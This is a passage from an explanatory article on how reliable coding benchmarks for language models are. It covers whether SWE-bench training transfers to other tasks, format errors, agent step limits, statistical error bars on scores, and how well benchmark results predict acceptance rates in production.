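After training, all seven models gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench, but 18 of their 28 other results fell. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the training did not carry over to other tasks. Method generation is a possible exception, since six of the seven models improved on it slightly. But the first four models in the table share a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which wrote only one answer per task. If its score was slightly low by chance, all four would seem to have improved.

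The researchers also trained two base models, using 3,180 other Django methods. Training on method generation raised the larger model's score on that task from 64.1% to 71.0%, and the smaller one's from 52.9% to 58.2%. Of the two models' six scores on the other three tests, five fell by 0.8 to 5.6 points and one rose by 1.2. Training on repair, by contrast, raised the models' method generation scores by 5.0 and 2.8 points.

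A model can therefore score higher by training on removed-method tasks without getting better at other programming work. The evidence for this comes from fairly small models and one simple training recipe. The largest developers train on many kinds of task at once, so their models may improve more evenly across them.

### Unreadable answers and wrong code

Some answers fail only because the grading script can't parse them. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such failures separately. Shibaev and colleagues did this by comparing each answer from the seven SWE-bench models with the base model's answer to the same Django task. When the base model passed and the other model failed, 47.2% of the failures came from unreadable output or wrong indentation, and the rest came from other mistakes in the code.

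The most extreme case is SWE-agent-LM-7B, which fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on method generation. It had learned to wrap its code in the tags its agent software expects. This made 113 previously correct answers unreadable, and another 54 answers had indentation errors. These two problems probably explain nearly all of the drop.

The researchers report that two models, this one and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes ignored the instructions. The seven models lost an average of 8.5 points across the three Django tasks, but the other five lost an average of only 1.6. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that SWE-bench training didn't help with other tasks than that it made the models worse at programming.

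The effect of a format error depends on how the model is used. A programmer can ignore stray tags around good code, but a tool that inserts the code automatically may break.

### Single answers and agents

All the Django scores above come from single answers without tools. Shibaev and colleagues also ran four of the models as agents on method generation. Each agent received the method's description and the file's location, but had to open the file itself and could submit only one answer.

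| Model | Single answer | Agent, 10 steps | Agent, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% | not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% | not tested |

With ten steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B probably often ran out before submitting a finished method. With 75 steps, it did about as well as with a single answer, with a difference of only 11 tasks. The tools didn't help here, perhaps because the single-answer prompt already contained the most useful file.

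SWE-bench scores may have risen so much largely because the extra training taught the model to operate the agent software. In the table, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could write 64% of the methods when asked directly, but only 9% when it had to work through that software. Its original SWE-bench score of 7.0% probably reflected the same difficulty.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at using tools. An agent that can run tests and correct its mistakes also has an advantage over a model that answers only once. In Breakpoint, Hariharan and colleagues showed agents the test errors after each attempt and found that success rose substantially with more tool calls and attempts. A removed-method score therefore means little unless it is reported with the tools, the number of steps and the number of attempts.

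### Stronger models and the room left

To check that their tasks were solvable, Shibaev and colleagues also tested eight commercial models, again with single answers and no tools:

| Model | Generation | Completion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.0% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 78.3% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.8% | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
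| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% | 51.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.7% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.6% | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.7% | 58.8% | 61.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro came second at writing removed methods (generation) and last at repairing the same methods. A *rank correlation* is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For these eight models, it is 0.55 between generation and completion, but only 0.26 between generation and repair. Eight models are too few for a precise figure, but a team that wanted help fixing bugs could easily have chosen the wrong model from the generation scores.

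Claude Opus 4.5 failed 43 of the 359 methods, or about 12%. Some of those failures may be correct answers that the tests rejected. If the tests reject 5% of correct answers, for example, a model could gain only about seven more percentage points. All eight models date from 2025, so current models may already have made much of that gain.

Results for current models are hard to find because their developers rarely report this kind of benchmark. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code-quality research, the coding benchmarks most often reported at the leading model launches of 2026 are Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, which test agents on longer tasks. Academic papers on removed-method tasks often compare search methods using cheaper, older models. *TICoder* (2026), for example, runs GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on CoderEval. The best earlier method in its comparison solved 52.2%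 of the Python tasks, but that score is weak evidence of what the newest models could do.

PolyCodeEval seems to leave more room for scores to rise, since the best result Yang and colleagues report is 71.7%, but that room may not last long. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

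Builders can make removed-method tasks harder by choosing methods that are more complex and more connected to other code. When Hariharan and colleagues kept only functions in the top tenth on both measures, each model's performance fell by nearly 40%.

Whole-project tasks are also larger, but not necessarily hard for models. Ding and colleagues tested 12 models from 2026 on NL2Repo-Bench, where an agent builds a small project from a description. The best, Claude Opus 5, fully completed 22.1% of the 104 projects. Yang and colleagues report that on the similar Zero2Repo, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 passed every hidden test in 14 of 17 projects. These results don't show whether the difference comes from better models or easier tasks.

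### How precise a score is

A score also depends on which methods the builders happened to choose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If a model solves a share $s$ of $n$ tasks, the *standard error*, the typical distance between the score and the model's true rate on the larger set, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

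For Claude Opus 4.5, with $s = 0.88$ and $n = 359$, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, in each direction, from roughly 85% to 91%.

#### A lead of six tasks

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 316 of the methods and Gemini 3 Pro solved 310. To judge this lead, researchers should look at the tasks on which the two models had different results, because tasks that both passed or both failed can't show which model is better. The published totals fit several possibilities:

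| Solved only by Claude Opus 4.5 | Solved only by Gemini 3 Pro | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 22 | 16 | about 40% |

The 22–16 split is much more plausible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, the two models here would have had different results on about 38 tasks, and Claude's 1.7-point lead over GPT-5 would have a margin of error of 3.4 points. Claude led by 6 tasks and would have needed to lead by 13 for the difference to be statistically clear.

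Benchmarks often can't reliably separate models with close scores. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming puzzles, and 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

#### More runs or more tasks

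Running every task several times adds little precision to a single score, though it is easier than building new tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran each puzzle five times, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the puzzles. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval around the typical model's score by only 14%.

Repeated runs help more when researchers compare two models on the same tasks. If both models tend to fail the same tasks, differences in task difficulty largely cancel out, and much of the remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in individual answers. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, researchers can detect a difference of about 8 points with one answer per problem, and 2 to 4 points by averaging many.

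#### Related methods from one project

Miller's simple formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but the Django methods come from only 58 files, and many belong to related classes. A model that wrongly assumed the shop stores prices in euros might fail `total`, the receipts and the refunds. A benchmark that included all three methods would count three failures, although they provide little more information than one.

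If tasks come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The Django test set has about 6.2 methods per file. With an invented correlation of 0.2, the margin for Claude Opus 4.5 grows by a factor of 1.43, from 3.4 to 4.8 points. The real correlation could be higher or lower. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

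Even the wider margin applies only to Django. A benchmark built from one project cannot measure how much a model's score varies between projects. That variation can be large, as GPT-4o's results on scikit-learn and Flask in REPOCOD showed. Testing thousands more Django methods would make the Django score more precise, but would not help a company predict how well the model would handle the company's own code.

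### Benchmark scores and use in production

The most direct way to find out whether a score predicts real use is to compare the two. Wu and colleagues did this with RepoMasterEval at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which was developing a model that suggests code as programmers type. They recorded the *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions that users accepted. The table shows how three later versions of the model differed from the first, in percentage points:

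| Measure | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval score | +0.8 | −8.9 | −14.8 |
| RepoMasterEval score, Python | −0.9 | +6.3 | +5.1 |
| Acceptance rate, Python | −0.1 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| RepoMasterEval score, TypeScript | +5.2 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Acceptance rate, TypeScript | +1.2 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

RepoMasterEval scores mostly rose and fell with the share of suggestions that users accepted, with a reported rank correlation of 0.96 over six months. HumanEval would have misled the developers, because version 1.3 scored almost 15 points lower on it than the first version, even though users accepted more of version 1.3's suggestions in both languages.

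This evidence is encouraging, but the paper lists only four versions, all of one company's model. Two unrelated measures would rank four versions in the same order by chance once in 24 times. The last two versions had extra training on the company's own repositories, which may have raised both measures. Users can also accept a suggestion that later turns out to be wrong.

RepoMasterEval scores may have predicted acceptance because the benchmark closely resembles the product. Both involve filling in missing code in the middle of a file, and the researchers used the same prompts for both. Most RepoMasterEval tasks hide only part of a function, so the result does not show that removed-method scores would predict acceptance equally well. It does suggest that a company should choose a benchmark that resembles how it will use the model.

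### The case for a general ability

Scores on different tasks are still related, because a much stronger model usually does better on nearly everything. On the three Django tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 beat Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 35, 26 and 60 points. Shibaev and colleagues accept that large, consistent gaps usually reflect a real difference in ability. They object to using one benchmark to choose between models with similar scores, or to judge models that developers have trained for that benchmark.

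Larger collections of results support the idea that models have a general ability. *Benchmark correlations*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single statistical factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

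The range of models tested affects these figures. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, which raises the correlations. The eight commercial models in the Django study span a much narrower range, which may be why their rankings agreed less. Similarly, *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from agent benchmarks, found that one common factor explained only 25% to 34% of the variation in how the benchmarks ranked the models.

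Even a strong common factor in benchmark scores has more than one possible explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, models may have one underlying ability that improves all their work, or developers may train them separately for many different tasks at once. The scores would look much the same in both cases. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that the dominant factor in such analyses often stands for model size.

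The explanation matters most to the shop's developers when they have an unusual task. A high removed-method score is a good sign for that task if models have one general ability. If models need separate training for each kind of work, the score is weak evidence about a task that nobody trained them for. The Django training experiments fit the separate-training explanation better, but only for small models with narrow training.

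A model that can generally write working code may also not write high-quality or secure code. *COMPASS* (2025) scored models' solutions for correctness, speed and code quality. Correctness had a correlation of 0.66 with speed but only 0.09 with quality. For security, *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a benchmark called SusVibes, on which 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure.
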